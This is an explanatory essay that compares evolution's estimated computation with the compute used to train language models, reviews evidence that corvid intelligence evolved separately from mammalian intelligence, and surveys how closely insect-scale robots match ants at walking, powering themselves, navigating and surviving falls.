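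Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar estimate eight years earlier by counting neurons. They assumed $10^{19}$ insects with $10^5$ neurons each, as many as a fruit fly has, and multiplied by ten to allow for all other animals. That gives $10^{25}$ neurons at any moment. The total then depends on how much detail of each neuron a computer has to simulate:

| Level of detail | Operations per neuron per second | Total over a billion years |
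| --- | --- | --- |
| Groups of neurons as units | 1 to 10 | $3 \times 10^{41}$ to $3 \times 10^{42}$ |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | $3 \times 10^{44}$ |
| Electrically realistic neurons | 1.2 million | $4 \times 10^{47}$ |
| Neurons with many compartments | 1.2 to 12 billion | $4 \times 10^{50}$ to $4 \times 10^{51}$ |

Shulman and Bostrom give a minimum about a thousand times lower than the table's, but multiplying the factors they list gives the table's totals. They concluded that computers couldn't match evolution by brute force even after another century of steady improvement.

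There are good reasons to think $10^{41}$ is too high. Much of natural selection acted on traits other than intelligence, such as immune defenses against evolving parasites, and mutations that had already proved lethal countless times kept recurring. Engineers could select for intelligence alone, using gradually harder tests. They could also score a design without simulating every neuron for a whole lifetime. Shulman and Bostrom say these advantages could lower the estimate by 5, 10 or 25 powers of ten, and that they know of no good way to narrow this down.

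The estimate also falls a lot if engineers don't have to repeat the earlier stages. Fewer than $10^7$ people were alive at any time before agriculture. If a human brain does about $10^{15}$ operations per second, a common middle estimate, then all human brains over 2.5 million years did fewer than $10^{36}$ operations in total.

But the estimate could also be too low. It covers only nervous systems, while a computer that reran evolution would also have to simulate bodies and their surroundings. Real neurons may do more than a simple model captures. The selection effect could raise the estimate too. If intelligence evolves on only one planet in a million, a search that could be relied on to find it would need about a million times as much computing, or $10^{47}$ operations.

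### Fifteen powers of ten

Nobody has rerun evolution, and AI developers haven't needed to. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year took under $10^{26}$ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, adds that Anthropic confirmed this includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more, and guesses about $3 \times 10^{26}$ for one of them. Even that would hardly change the comparison, because the estimate for evolution is about $10^{15}$ (a million billion) times larger.

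Cotra also estimated in her report that a human brain does about $10^{24}$ operations while growing up. The training runs are much closer to this figure, since a run of $10^{26}$ operations is about a hundred times as large.

Models trained with a tiny fraction of $10^{41}$, the estimate of evolution's total computation, can prove new theorems and write software. This is strong evidence that highly capable AI never required that much. The conclusion holds even if the estimate is far too high, since a total of $10^{31}$ would still be 100,000 times more than one of these training runs. So people who inferred from the size of evolution's search that machine intelligence must be very far off were wrong, at least about abstract reasoning.

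The gap of $10^{15}$ doesn't mean that engineers search that many times more efficiently than evolution, partly because the $10^{26}$ figure covers only the computation for a single successful run. According to a Chinese press account, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan also wrote that developers still need enormous amounts of computing for experiments and synthetic data. A fair comparison would include every experiment and failed run that led to the final recipe, just as the figure for evolution includes every worm that died without descendants. If all of that hypothetically took 10,000 times as much computation as the final run, the gap would shrink from $10^{15}$ to $10^{11}$.

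Language models also learn from human writing, a product of evolution and culture that evolution itself didn't have to learn from. Nobody knows how much of the gap this explains, but developers' measurements suggest that it doesn't account for everything the models can do. Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was almost the same for OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3, at 0.904, 0.904 and 0.902. Yet 机器之心 reports that their scores on Anthropic's combined index of capabilities rose from 127 to 142.5 and then 149. Kaplan attributes gains like these to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces what works. But reinforcement learning started from networks already trained on human writing, so we can't tell from these scores what practice would achieve without that earlier training.

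Evolution and language model training also produced different things. Most of the $10^{41}$ operations kept small animals feeding, fleeing and mating, and evolution also produced their bodies. A language model does much of what an educated person does at a desk, but has no body to look after. Comparing the number of operations treats everything else evolution produced as a by-product of the search for human reasoning.

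### From minds to bodies

The evolutionary argument partly applies to bodily resilience. Animals that heal and keep moving when hurt show that physics allows such machines, just as birds showed that flight was possible. The selection effect is also weaker for resilience than for human intelligence, because tough bodies are common in lineages that never produced observers. If evolving a cockroach that can run on five legs from a simple animal were astronomically hard, we wouldn't expect such cockroaches to exist.

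But all these animals have living cells that divide, replace themselves and build tissue, and observers had to descend from something that had them. Because of this selection effect, the origin of cells could have been extremely unlikely without our being able to tell. This may not matter for building a mind, because engineers can run one on silicon. But a body that heals as animals do depends on cell biology, so engineers would have to either find another way to repair a machine or use living tissue.

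The comparison of operations applies even less well to robots. The figure of $10^{41}$ includes only what nervous systems computed, and leaves out how bones, skin and tendons performed under load. Evolution tested those in the physical world, in real time. Shulman and Bostrom considered evolving intelligence in real robot bodies to avoid simulating the world, and thought it might take millions of years to repeat the important developments. Engineers who design robots deliberately should need far fewer trials than evolution did, but they can't work out how many from the saving of fifteen powers of ten in training a language model.

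## Corvid brains and the existence of a second route to intelligence

Corvids, the family of crows, ravens, rooks, jays and magpies, do about as well as apes on many tests of reasoning, though their brains look very different. Their last common ancestor with mammals was a lizard-like animal that lived about 320 million years ago. If complex thought evolved separately in the two lineages after that, at least two kinds of brain can support it. Researchers dispute both claims this conclusion depends on, that the birds are as clever as they seem and that their brains developed the relevant circuits independently.

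### Tools, tokens and calls

Corvids hide food for later, but this could be a specialised instinct rather than general planning. So Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, gave ravens tasks unrelated to hiding food. A raven first had five trials to learn that a stone of a certain size opened a box with a reward inside. It also learned that other objects didn't open it. The next day the researchers showed the raven the baited box, took the box away, and later let the raven choose between the stone and several useless objects. They brought the box back 15 minutes after the choice.

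According to Scientific American, the ravens picked the stone nearly 80% of the time, and successfully used the tools they had picked 86% of the time. They did almost as well when they had to keep a bottle cap and trade it for food. They still preferred the useful object when they had to give up a small treat to get it or wait 17 hours to use it. The results are impressive, but Kabadayi and Osvath tested only four birds in each condition.

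New Caledonian crows use tools in the wild. Von Bayern, Danel and colleagues (2018), in *Compound tool construction by New Caledonian crows*, tested whether the crows could also make a kind of tool they had never seen. The researchers put food out of reach in a box and gave eight crows only pieces that were too short to get it. Some pieces were hollow, so others fitted inside them. Without being shown how, four of the eight crows pushed pieces together and used the longer stick to get the food. One crow later made tools from three and four pieces.

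In 2024, researchers at the University of Tübingen published a test of vocal control in crows. Three carrion crows learned to make one to four calls in response to arbitrary signs and sounds, and then to peck a target to show they had finished. They made mistakes, especially with the larger numbers, but the sound of the first call predicted how many calls would follow, which suggests that a crow had chosen the number before it started calling.

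### Do the birds plan?

The raven result has a simpler explanation. The stone had led to food in training, so the ravens may have come to value the stone itself. A raven that picks the object it values most will then pick the stone, without imagining the box's return. In 2018 the biologist Johan Lind simulated a learner that works this way and found that it reproduced the pattern of the ravens' choices.

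Osvath himself had raised the same problem in *Great apes can defer exchange* (Osvath and Persson, 2013), which pointed out that when animals have had a lot of training with an object they can trade, they may simply have learned an association. The ravens had also learned to barter before their test. *Carrion Crows and Azure-Winged Magpies Show No Prosocial Tendencies* gives another reason to distrust token tests. When the birds had no tokens, they sometimes pushed other objects through the mesh to the experimenter. They may have learned that handing something over brings food, without attaching any value to the token.

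A better test makes several objects valuable, so that a bird can't choose correctly by value alone. In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) used two devices that needed different tools. They taught crows a routine in which the birds saw one of the devices baited, chose among five objects five minutes later, and got access to the device ten minutes after that. The crows tended to take the tool that matched the device they had just seen rather than the one that had worked on the other device. Thomas Suddendorf and Alex Taylor, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier criticised the raven study, which makes the result more persuasive. It still doesn't show what the crows were thinking, since seeing a device could simply prompt them to look for a particular tool. Boeckle and colleagues note that two decades of research have produced no consensus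 on whether animals plan for specific future events.

Some of the other evidence is also shaky. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* reports that scrub jays hid food where they expected no breakfast the next day, but that the result didn't replicate in Canada jays.

The evidence for corvid intelligence goes beyond planning. In *Why birds are smart*, Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose cite a review of 28 kinds of cognitive ability which concluded that corvids, parrots and primates perform at similar levels. Ravens also did as well as chimpanzees and orangutans on a set of tests designed for primates, except on spatial tasks. A separate trick probably doesn't explain each of these results. But birds and primates could reach the same score in different ways, and *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* cautions against inferring similar mechanisms from similar behaviour.

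The comparison with robots depends less on how ravens think than the comparison with apes does. Even if ravens choose stones only by learned value, they learned the value of a new object in five trials and acted on it 17 hours later, which would be a useful ability in a machine.

### How a small brain holds so many neurons

A chimpanzee's brain weighs about 400 grams, nearly 30 times as much as a raven's, which weighs about 12 to 15 grams. The difference in neuron count is much smaller. Olkowicz and colleagues found in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016) that parrots and songbirds, which include corvids, have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass.

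Corvids also have a larger share of their neurons in the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, than primates do. In mammals the pallium includes the cortex, and in both birds and mammals flexible behaviour depends mostly on it. Güntürkün and colleagues report that the pallium holds 78% of the brain's neurons in songbirds, the group that includes corvids, compared with 62% in parrots and 19% in primates. The raven's pallium has fewer neurons than the chimpanzee's, about 1.2 billion against 7.4 billion, but it has more per gram of brain, at 86 million (assuming a 14-gram brain) against 18 million.

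Birds can pack neurons this tightly because the neurons are small and stay small. In most mammals, neurons get larger as the brain gains more of them, so the brain's mass $M$ grows faster than the number of neurons $N$:

$$M \propto N^{a}$$

Ströckens, Neves and colleagues (2022), in *High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance in corvid species*, report that $a$ is close to 1 in the pallium of songbirds and parrots, so ten times as many neurons take only about ten times as much tissue. If $a$ were 1.5, they would take about 32 times as much. Primates also have an $a$ close to 1, which is rare, but their neurons are larger. The birds' neurons are probably small because extra weight makes flying harder. *Bird brains* adds that close packing may also make processing faster, presumably because signals travel shorter distances.

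Even though its neurons are small, the raven has only a sixth as many pallial neurons as the chimpanzee. Ströckens and colleagues think the number of neurons in the associative areas matters more. These areas combine information, while other areas receive it directly from the senses or send commands to the muscles. To test the idea, the researchers compared three kinds of crow with chickens, pigeons and ostriches. They ground up each region of the brain, stained the cell nuclei and counted them under a microscope.

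The ostrich was the critical case because it has the largest brain of any living bird but no reputation for cleverness. Its forebrain weighed about three times as much as a crow's, but the crows had over 300 million pallial neurons in each half of the brain, compared with 200 million in the ostrich, and twice as many neurons in the associative areas. Pigeons and chickens had fewer than 100 million pallial neurons per half, though these were packed about as densely as the crows'. So neither density nor size alone is enough. But the study covered only six species, so it can't separate the effect of associative neurons from the effects of other differences between crows and ostriches.

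Güntürkün and colleagues add that a crow has about as many associative neurons as a chimpanzee has in its prefrontal cortex, the area behind the forehead that handles planning and self-control. They admit that this comparison favors the crow, since chimpanzees also have associative neurons outside the prefrontal cortex.

### Similar circuits, built differently

The mammalian neocortex is a sheet with six layers. Most of a bird's pallium looks like clusters of neurons without layers, and until the 1960s anatomists took this as a sign that birds acted mostly on reflex. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes how Harvey Karten then traced the connections and found circuits that resembled those of the neocortex. Karten concluded that birds and mammals had inherited them from a common ancestor. Decades later, Luis Puelles compared embryos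 and concluded that the circuits had evolved separately, because those in birds grow from a different part of the embryonic pallium.

Three papers in *Science* in February 2025 combined the two kinds of evidence. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues studied a sensory circuit in chicks, mice and geckos. In all three animals, input neurons receive signals from the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and pass them to integrator neurons, which pass them to output neurons that send the result elsewhere. The researchers injected embryos at different ages with a chemical that marks newly formed cells, and later checked which of the three types of neuron the marked cells had become.

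In the mouse, output neurons form first, then input neurons, then integrators. In the chick's main circuit, input neurons form first. Chicks have a second such circuit, in which all three types form at about the same time, although it had seemed the likelier match because it grows from the same embryonic region as the neocortex. Geckos have one circuit that forms in roughly the mammalian order and another that forms like the chick's, but Rueda-Alaña and colleagues had only eight gecko embryos for each circuit.

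They also compared gene activity in early-forming neurons, about 3,000 each from the chick and the mouse. Inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons, were very similar in both species. The researchers sorted the excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, into six groups by gene activity, and four of the groups came almost entirely from one species.

The other two papers broadly agree. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* finds that birds share most types of inhibitory neuron with mammals and reptiles, but that the excitatory types have diverged except in the region around the hippocampus, which is important for memory. It also finds that neurons from different parts of the bird embryo can end up with similar gene activity. *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* used deep learning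 to compare the stretches of DNA that switch genes on in each type of cell. These switches were very similar in the inhibitory neurons of birds and mammals. Quanta Magazine reports that mice, chickens and humans also share some of the DNA that influences how the neocortex and its bird counterpart develop.

All three papers used chickens, whose intelligence is not usually compared with that of apes. The papers provide good evidence about how bird brains in general evolved, but not direct evidence about the areas that crows use to solve problems. The best evidence about those areas comes from the nidopallium caudolaterale, a region at the back of the bird pallium that does much of what the prefrontal cortex does in mammals. For example, neurons there keep firing while a crow holds something in memory, and some respond to abstract rules. Güntürkün and colleagues argue that the two regions must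 have evolved separately, because they develop from different parts of the embryo.

More than half of the bird pallium, the part that processes the senses, has layers and columns much like those of the neocortex, which complicates the claim that birds have no cortex. The nidopallium caudolaterale lacks this structure, so layers may be a particularly good design for seeing and hearing, but they don't seem necessary for complex thought.

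### What the common ancestor had

The argument for separate evolution depends on the assumption that if two species inherit a circuit, they also inherit the way of building it. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues defend this assumption with evidence from the cerebellum, where the same method shows neurons forming in the same order across species. But they acknowledge that the common ancestor may already have had the circuit, and that evolution may have preserved it because it was useful while the way of building it changed. They think separate evolution is the simpler explanation, but concede that their method can't definitively rule out common descent.

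The experts interviewed by Quanta Magazine drew different conclusions from the same data. Maria Tosches, who studies brain development, thought the results supported Puelles, while Güntürkün thought they were closer to Karten's view. Fernando García-Moreno, who led the work on the three-station circuit, said Puelles and Karten had both been right.

García-Moreno's group later compared turtles with geckos. In *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints*, Jiménez, Moreno-Cerdá and colleagues (2026) concluded that several regions of the pallium were probably already present in the common ancestor of reptiles, birds and mammals, including the region from which much of the crow's associative pallium developed. The circuits could still have evolved separately, since a region can exist long before it supports intelligent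 behavior. Biologists still disagree about how many basic divisions the pallium has and which parts correspond across species, so the dispute over ancestry isn't close to being resolved.

### A rough estimate of the raven's computing power

If a raven's pallium did far more computation than a robot's onboard computer, hardware alone could explain why robots are less capable. A common way to estimate the computation is to count each signal that crosses a synapse, the junction between two neurons, as one operation:

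$$\text{operations per second} \approx \text{neurons} \times \text{synapses per neuron} \times \text{spikes per second}$$

| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pallial neurons | 1.2 billion | 1.2 billion | 1.2 billion | counts in ravens |
| Synapses per neuron | 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 | guess, from mammals |
| Average spikes per second | 1 | 3 | 10 | guess |
| Operations per second | $1.2 \times 10^{12}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{13}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{14}$ | product |

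Only the number of neurons is well established. Small neurons may have room for fewer synapses, which would lower the estimate, while birds' warm brains may allow faster firing, which would raise it. The least certain assumption is that one signal equals one operation. If it takes 100 operations to reproduce what a synapse does with a signal, every total in the table rises a hundredfold.

The power can be estimated from the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts and has 86 billion neurons, or about $2.3 \times 10^{-10}$ watts for each. Güntürkün and colleagues cite a measurement that pigeon neurons use a third as much energy as mammalian ones. If this holds for ravens, the pallium needs

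$$1.2 \times 10^{9} \times \frac{2.3 \times 10^{-10}}{3} \approx 0.1 \text{ watts}$$

The true figure could be several times higher, because most human neurons are in the cerebellum and use much less energy than those in the cortex.

For comparison, Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer for humanoid robots that went on sale in August 2025, can do up to about $2 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second on 40 to 130 watts. That peak rate is for very low-precision arithmetic that skips zeros. With 8-bit numbers and no skipping, the rate is about a quarter as high. Both rates exceed even the high estimate for the raven, though not if each signal takes 100 operations. The computer also uses at least several hundred times as much power as the raven's brain.

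Memory looks like a tighter limit than arithmetic. On the middle estimate, the raven's pallium has 3.6 trillion synapses. Storing the strength of each in one byte would take 3.6 terabytes, nearly 30 times Jetson Thor's 128 gigabytes of memory. Its processor would also spend most of its time waiting for data, because it would need to read about 11 terabytes per second from memory and can read only about 0.27. A brain doesn't have to fetch synaptic strengths from a separate memory, because each synapse both stores its strength and applies it.

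A robot doesn't have to imitate a raven synapse by synapse, and a well-designed program might need far fewer computing resources. The estimate mainly suggests that faster processors alone wouldn't make a robot as clever as a raven, because nobody knows what program to run on them.

### What a second route proves

Corvids are strong evidence against the view that complex thought needs a large brain or a six-layered cortex, but they don't settle whether it needs a large number of neurons. If a bird-style brain kept the raven's neuron density as it grew, it could hold as many pallial neurons as a human cortex, about 16 billion, in roughly 190 grams, compared with around 1,400 grams for a human brain. No bird has ever had such a brain, so the second route has only been shown to produce intelligence comparable to that of apes, and we can only guess whether it could produce more.

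Evolution came across two good designs for a mind, which may suggest that such designs are common. AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019) argues more cautiously that if birds and primates with equal numbers of neurons perform equally well, more than one arrangement works. It adds, more speculatively, that working arrangements may be fairly easy to find once an animal has enough neurons. To test the premise of equal performance, AI Impacts asked 83 people to rate anonymous descriptions of how two parrots and two monkeys behave in the wild. The raters judged the animals with more neurons to be more intelligent on the whole, and didn't favour either birds or primates. This is weak evidence, since the ratings measure how clever a description sounds to people who have never studied the animal.

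The 2025 papers can be used to argue the opposite, that good designs are rare. Two lineages that evolved separately for 320 million years ended up with much the same sensory circuit, when they might have ended up with very different ones if good designs were common. Tosches told Quanta Magazine that there are "limited degrees of freedom" for building an intelligent brain, at least among vertebrates. Güntürkün and colleagues list four features that clever birds and clever mammals share and that may be hard to do without: many associative neurons; an area like the prefrontal cortex; a dense supply of dopamine, a chemical that signals when an action has succeeded, to associative areas; and a working memory that depends on short bursts of activity. They call the list speculative, but if it's right, workable designs may be rare, and evolution may have found the same few twice because it started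 close to them.

The corvid route to intelligence started close to the mammalian one. The common ancestor of birds and mammals already had neurons, synapses, a pallium and the inhibitory cells that both groups still share, and each lineage modified that brain. Because both successes came from the same starting point, we can infer little from them about how long it would take to find a third design from a different one, such as a computer chip. Octopus brains have much less in common with ours, so they are better evidence that very different layouts can work, but they too are made of neurons.

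Engineers have already found what could be a third design. The networks behind language models have neither a cortex nor a bird's clusters, and they reason about mathematics far better than any raven. However, they learned from human writing and have no body to control. Ravens compare better on the kind of problem they solve themselves. Google's robot arms made about 800,000 attempts while learning to pick up objects, while a raven worked out what a stone was for in five trials. But the raven drew on everything it had inherited and on what it had already learned about stones and boxes, and an engineer who copied the layout of its brain would get neither.

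## How close robots come to an ant

A raven is a hard standard for a robot to meet, so people on both sides of the argument often use the ant instead. A worker ant weighs a few milligrams and has perhaps 250,000 neurons, compared with more than a billion in a raven's pallium. It can still walk over almost anything, find its way home, feed itself and survive a fall from a roof.

Robots can compare poorly with ants. In *One Day Robots May Be As Smart As Ants*, Gardels quotes the ecologist Rob Dunn, who calls social insects "everything that one imagines self-teaching robots might someday be". Leafcutter ants farm fungus, and some ants build bridges out of their own bodies. Dunn adds that these behaviors come from fixed rules that each ant follows, not from individual ants inventing them.

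Optimists like the ant because it does so much with so little brain. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), Moravec estimated the computing power needed to match the retina and extrapolated to about 50 billion instructions per second per gram of brain. An ant's brain weighs very roughly 0.1 milligrams, so it would need about 5 million instructions per second, which desktop computers reached in the 1980s. Moravec called the extrapolation risky, and insect neurons are so small that the true figure could be much higher. But even if it were a thousand times higher, a phone could handle it. If robots still can't do what ants do, a lack of computing power is probably not the main reason.

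### Walking and carrying

The robots that walk best over rough ground are far bigger than ants. In 2022 researchers at ETH Zurich reported that ANYmal, a battery-powered, four-legged robot weighing about 50 kilograms, had climbed 120 metres up a hill near the city in 31 minutes. *Terrain characterization and locomotion adaptation in a small-scale lizard-inspired robot* (2026) points out that engineers can't simply shrink such machines, which perform worse at small sizes. A robot a few centimetres tall has to push through material that a large one steps over, and the best way to push depends on the material. The paper's robot estimates what kind of ground it is on and adjusts how its belly presses against the ground.

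HAMR-Jr, which Kaushik Jayaram and colleagues at Harvard modelled on a cockroach, is the best-known insect-sized walking robot. It weighs about 0.3 grams, fits on a penny and gets its power through a wire. It runs at about 30 centimetres per second, or 14 body lengths per second. CU Boulder compares its speed to a cheetah's, which is accurate only relative to body length. It runs well forwards and backwards but is worse at moving sideways or over bumps, whereas cockroaches run on porcelain, dirt and gravel, climb walls and squeeze through cracks. Jayaram's later robot mCLARI can move in any direction in a confined space.

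*Control of Microrobots with Reinforcement Learning under On-Device Compute Constraints* (2025) reports that researchers have often demonstrated insect-scale walking robots with the power supply and control electronics off the robot. Other such robots move in fixed patterns without feedback, which makes them vulnerable to interference.

Ants are famous for carrying many times their own weight, but much of this comes from being small. A muscle's strength depends on its cross-section, which grows with the square of body length $\ell$, while weight grows with the cube:

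$$\frac{\text{strength}}{\text{weight}} \propto \frac{\ell^2}{\ell^3} = \frac{1}{\ell}$$

If an 8-millimetre ant can carry 20 times its weight, the same ant enlarged to 1.6 metres could carry only a tenth of its weight. A fair comparison is therefore with robots of the same size. RoBeetle, an 88-milligram crawler that Néstor Pérez-Arancibia's group described in 2020, can carry 2.6 times its weight, which is respectable but much less than an ant can carry.

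### Why small machines are hard to power

Electric motors get weaker for their weight as they shrink. A motor turns because a magnetic field pushes on a wire that carries a current. Suppose engineers scale down every dimension and keep the current per square millimetre of wire the same. The current then falls as $\ell^2$, the push on the wire as $\ell^3$, and the torque, which is push times radius, as $\ell^4$. A muscle's pull falls only as $\ell^2$ and its torque as $\ell^3$. Since mass also falls as $\ell^3$,

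$$\frac{\text{motor torque}}{\text{mass}} \propto \ell \qquad\qquad \frac{\text{muscle torque}}{\text{mass}} \propto 1$$

A motor a tenth of the size therefore produces about a tenth of the torque per gram, while muscle loses nothing. (Small motors shed heat more easily, so they can take more current, which recovers part of the loss.)

Designers of very small robots often use piezoelectric actuators, thin layered strips that bend under a voltage. Their performance is close to that of muscle. Burden and colleagues put the torque of HAMR-Jr's 24-milligram actuators at 11 newton-metres per kilogram, compared with 10 to 60 for the muscles of a cockroach's hind leg. Their power is 160 watts per kilogram, about three times the cockroach's. However, they reach high power only by vibrating fast. The actuators of the larger HAMR robot produce over 300 watts per kilogram on their own at 1,600 cycles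 per second, but only 38 watts per kilogram when they drive its legs at 75 cycles per second. Piezoelectric actuators also need high voltages, and the circuits that supply these add weight.

Storing energy is a bigger problem. Burden and colleagues calculate that body fat delivers about 6.7 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, compared with about 0.2 for the batteries in running robots. A large robot can make up for this by stopping to recharge, but a flying robot the size of an insect may be unable to lift a battery. *Untethered flight of an insect-sized flapping-wing microscale aerial vehicle* describes this problem in Harvard's RoboBee, which by 2016 could carry 160 milligrams. The electronics weighed 91 milligrams, and the smallest battery on the market weighed six times the remaining 69. The team used solar cells instead, and the robot flew for less than a second at a time under lamps about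 three times as bright as sunlight.

Since then, engineers have solved most of the separate problems of insect-sized flight, but on different robots:

- **Battery.** *An untethered sub-gram flapping-wing flight system achieves sustained self-stabilizing and controllable flight* describes a 984-milligram robot that flies with its own battery. The battery and the power circuit make up more than half its weight.
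- **Size.** Sui, Yue and colleagues, in *Untethered subcentimeter flying robots*, report a 21-milligram robot with a span of 9.4 millimetres. An external magnetic field drives it, so it can fly only inside the apparatus.
- **Sensing and computing.** In November 2026 MIT researchers presented a 1.29-gram flapping robot with its own sensors and processor. Zewe (2026), in *This featherweight, flying robot carries its own sensors and computers*, reports that these electronics weigh 244 milligrams and that the robot could land on a sunflower outside the laboratory's motion-capture system. It still gets its power through a wire. In the tests that EconoTimes' *MIT Robot Flies With Onboard Sensors and Flight Control* (2026) describes, it hovered for 10 seconds and flew between two points 30 centimetres apart.

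An insect of this size combines all three abilities and has weight to spare for a gut and eggs.

### Finding the way home

Desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* wander in search of food, on journeys of up to a kilometre, and then walk more or less straight home. They can't follow scent trails because the heat destroys them. Instead they use path integration, which means keeping a running total of their own movements. At each step the ant needs only its heading $\psi$ and the distance $d$ it has just covered:

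$$x \leftarrow x + d\cos\psi \qquad\qquad y \leftarrow y + d\sin\psi$$

Home is then in the direction $(-x, -y)$. An ant that ends up 30 metres east and 40 metres north of home is 50 metres away from it, however winding its route. The ant only has to remember the equivalent of two numbers, not the whole route.

The ant gets its heading from the pattern of polarised light in the sky. It judges distance by counting its steps and by how fast the ground moves across its eyes. In 2006 biologists tested step counting by gluing stilts to the legs of ants that had just walked 10 metres to a feeder. On the way home, the ants walked about 15 metres before they started looking for the nest.

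Path integration accumulates errors. If the compass drifts by 5 degrees between the outward and return journeys, a 50-metre walk home ends more than 4 metres from the nest. So ants also remember what the nest's surroundings look like and use these views to correct the error.

*AntBot* (Dupeyroux, Serres and Viollet, 2019) describes a six-legged robot that navigates by path integration. Its eyes had 14 pixels. Two, behind rotating polarising filters, served as a compass equivalent to two rows of 374 light sensors. The other 12 measured how fast the ground moved past, and the robot also counted its strides. IEEE Spectrum's *Robot attempts to navigate as well as a tiny desert ant* gives the compass's median error as 0.02 degrees under slight cloud and 0.59 degrees under an overcast sky.

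Dupeyroux and colleagues tested five versions of path integration over 130 homing trials. The best one, which used all the ant's cues, had a mean error of 0.67% of the distance travelled, or about 9 centimetres on a 14-metre trip. CNRS's *The first walking robot that moves without GPS* (2019) mentions a precision of up to 1 centimetre, which must be a best case. TheScienceBreaker's *AntBot is able to go home like desert ants* calls the robot 100 times more accurate than GPS, but GPS errors don't grow with distance. If AntBot's error grew at the same rate over a kilometre, it would end up about 7 metres off, which is no better than GPS. The 2.3-kilogram robot couldn't walk that far, because overheating motors and a limited power supply restricted it to about 15 metres at a time, according to Gizmodo.

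AntBot had no memory for views. *Visual route following for tiny autonomous robots* (van Dijk, De Wagter and de Croon, 2024) describes a 56-gram drone, with 192 kilobytes of working memory, that does. As the drone flies out, it takes a panoramic picture every metre or two. It averages each picture vertically into a single row of brightness values, keeps only the broadest light and dark patterns in that row, and stores the result in 16 bytes. On the way back, it flies by path integration to roughly where it took the last picture, then moves to make its current view match the stored one. This cancels the error accumulated in path integration, and the drone sets off for the next picture.

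For a 56-metre route, the drone used 0.65 kilobytes to store 31 pictures and two or three short movement records between each pair. Ordinary mapping methods need hundreds of megabytes for a medium-sized space. Much of the reduction in memory comes from path integration. When van Dijk and colleagues made the drone navigate by pictures alone, it needed one every 25 centimetres and flew so slowly that the battery ran out before it had finished one stretch. The main drawback is that the drone has to retrace its outward route, however roundabout, while an ant takes a short cut.

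The same laboratory has since removed that limitation. In *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights*, Ou, Hagenaars and colleagues (2026) copied the short flights that young bees make around the hive before they start foraging. Their drone first loops around its home taking pictures, and uses path integration to label each picture with the direction and distance home. A small neural network learns to predict the label from the picture. The drone can then fly far away, come straight back by path integration, and use the network to steer over the last few metres.

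On flights of 30 to 110 metres, the drone came within half a metre of home every time, using a network of only 868 parameters (3.4 kilobytes). Over 200 to 600 metres outdoors, it succeeded 70% of the time with a 42-kilobyte network. On one flight of about 600 metres, it came back along an almost straight path of 150 metres. High wind reduced the success rate to 50%, mainly because the drone has to lean into the wind, which tilts its camera. The results come from only four or five flights in each setting. Ou and colleagues had to put objects on the ground as landmarks in the large open field. They trained the network on a laptop for most of the tests, though training on the drone worked too. Unlike ants, the drone doesn't yet search systematically for its home if it misses it.

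Ou and colleagues also compared how accurately animals and machines integrate their paths. They calculated how large an area around home a drone would have to learn for 99% of return flights to end inside it. This was 3.8% of the total flight area with the drone's own accuracy, and 7.6% and 3.4% with rough estimates of the accuracy of desert ants and honeybees, respectively. A better direction sensor would reduce the drone's figure to 0.24%. Robots therefore already integrate their paths about as accurately as insects do, but ants are still better at the whole task because they cope with more kinds of terrain and weather and can look for the nest when they miss it.

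### Endurance, falls and teamwork

The smallest robots run longest on chemical fuel. RoBeetle burns methanol on the surface of a wire that contracts when heated, and it can crawl for about two hours on a full tank, though at less than a millimetre per second. The 4.2-gram CoulombFly, which researchers in China described in 2024, flew for an hour on natural sunlight. An earlier 750-milligram flapping robot from MIT hovered for 1,000 seconds, but drew its power through a wire.

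Individual ants aren't very durable either. A *Cataglyphis* worker survives only about six days on average after it starts foraging, mostly because of predators. Moravec noted that insects "routinely take lethal risks", and that ants following a scent trail can get trapped if the trail forms a circle. A colony survives these losses because it keeps replacing its workers. By contrast, Moravec reported that industrial customers in the 1990s rejected robots that got stuck or lost after a month of flawless operation, and wanted at least six months between mistakes.

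Falls are the ability on which robots come closest. A falling body stops speeding up when air resistance equals its weight, at a speed of

$$v = \sqrt{\frac{2mg}{\rho C A}}$$

where $m$ is its mass, $A$ the area it presents to the air, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity, $\rho$ the density of air and $C$ a number near 1 that depends on its shape. An ant of 5 milligrams with an area of 5 square millimetres reaches about 4 metres per second, as if it had fallen less than a metre without air resistance. A person reaches about 55. The ant survives mainly because it is small, and small robots get the same benefit. The 16-gram, battery-powered runner DASH, which engineers at Berkeley built in 2009, survived a fall of 28 metres and could still run.

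Soft materials also help. In 2019 another Berkeley group described a flat robot weighing about 65 milligrams that kept working after a person stepped on it. *Built to Take a Hit* (Owens, 2026) describes the newest example, a butterfly-sized flying robot that has flexible wings and a soft actuator and recovers from collisions and crushing.

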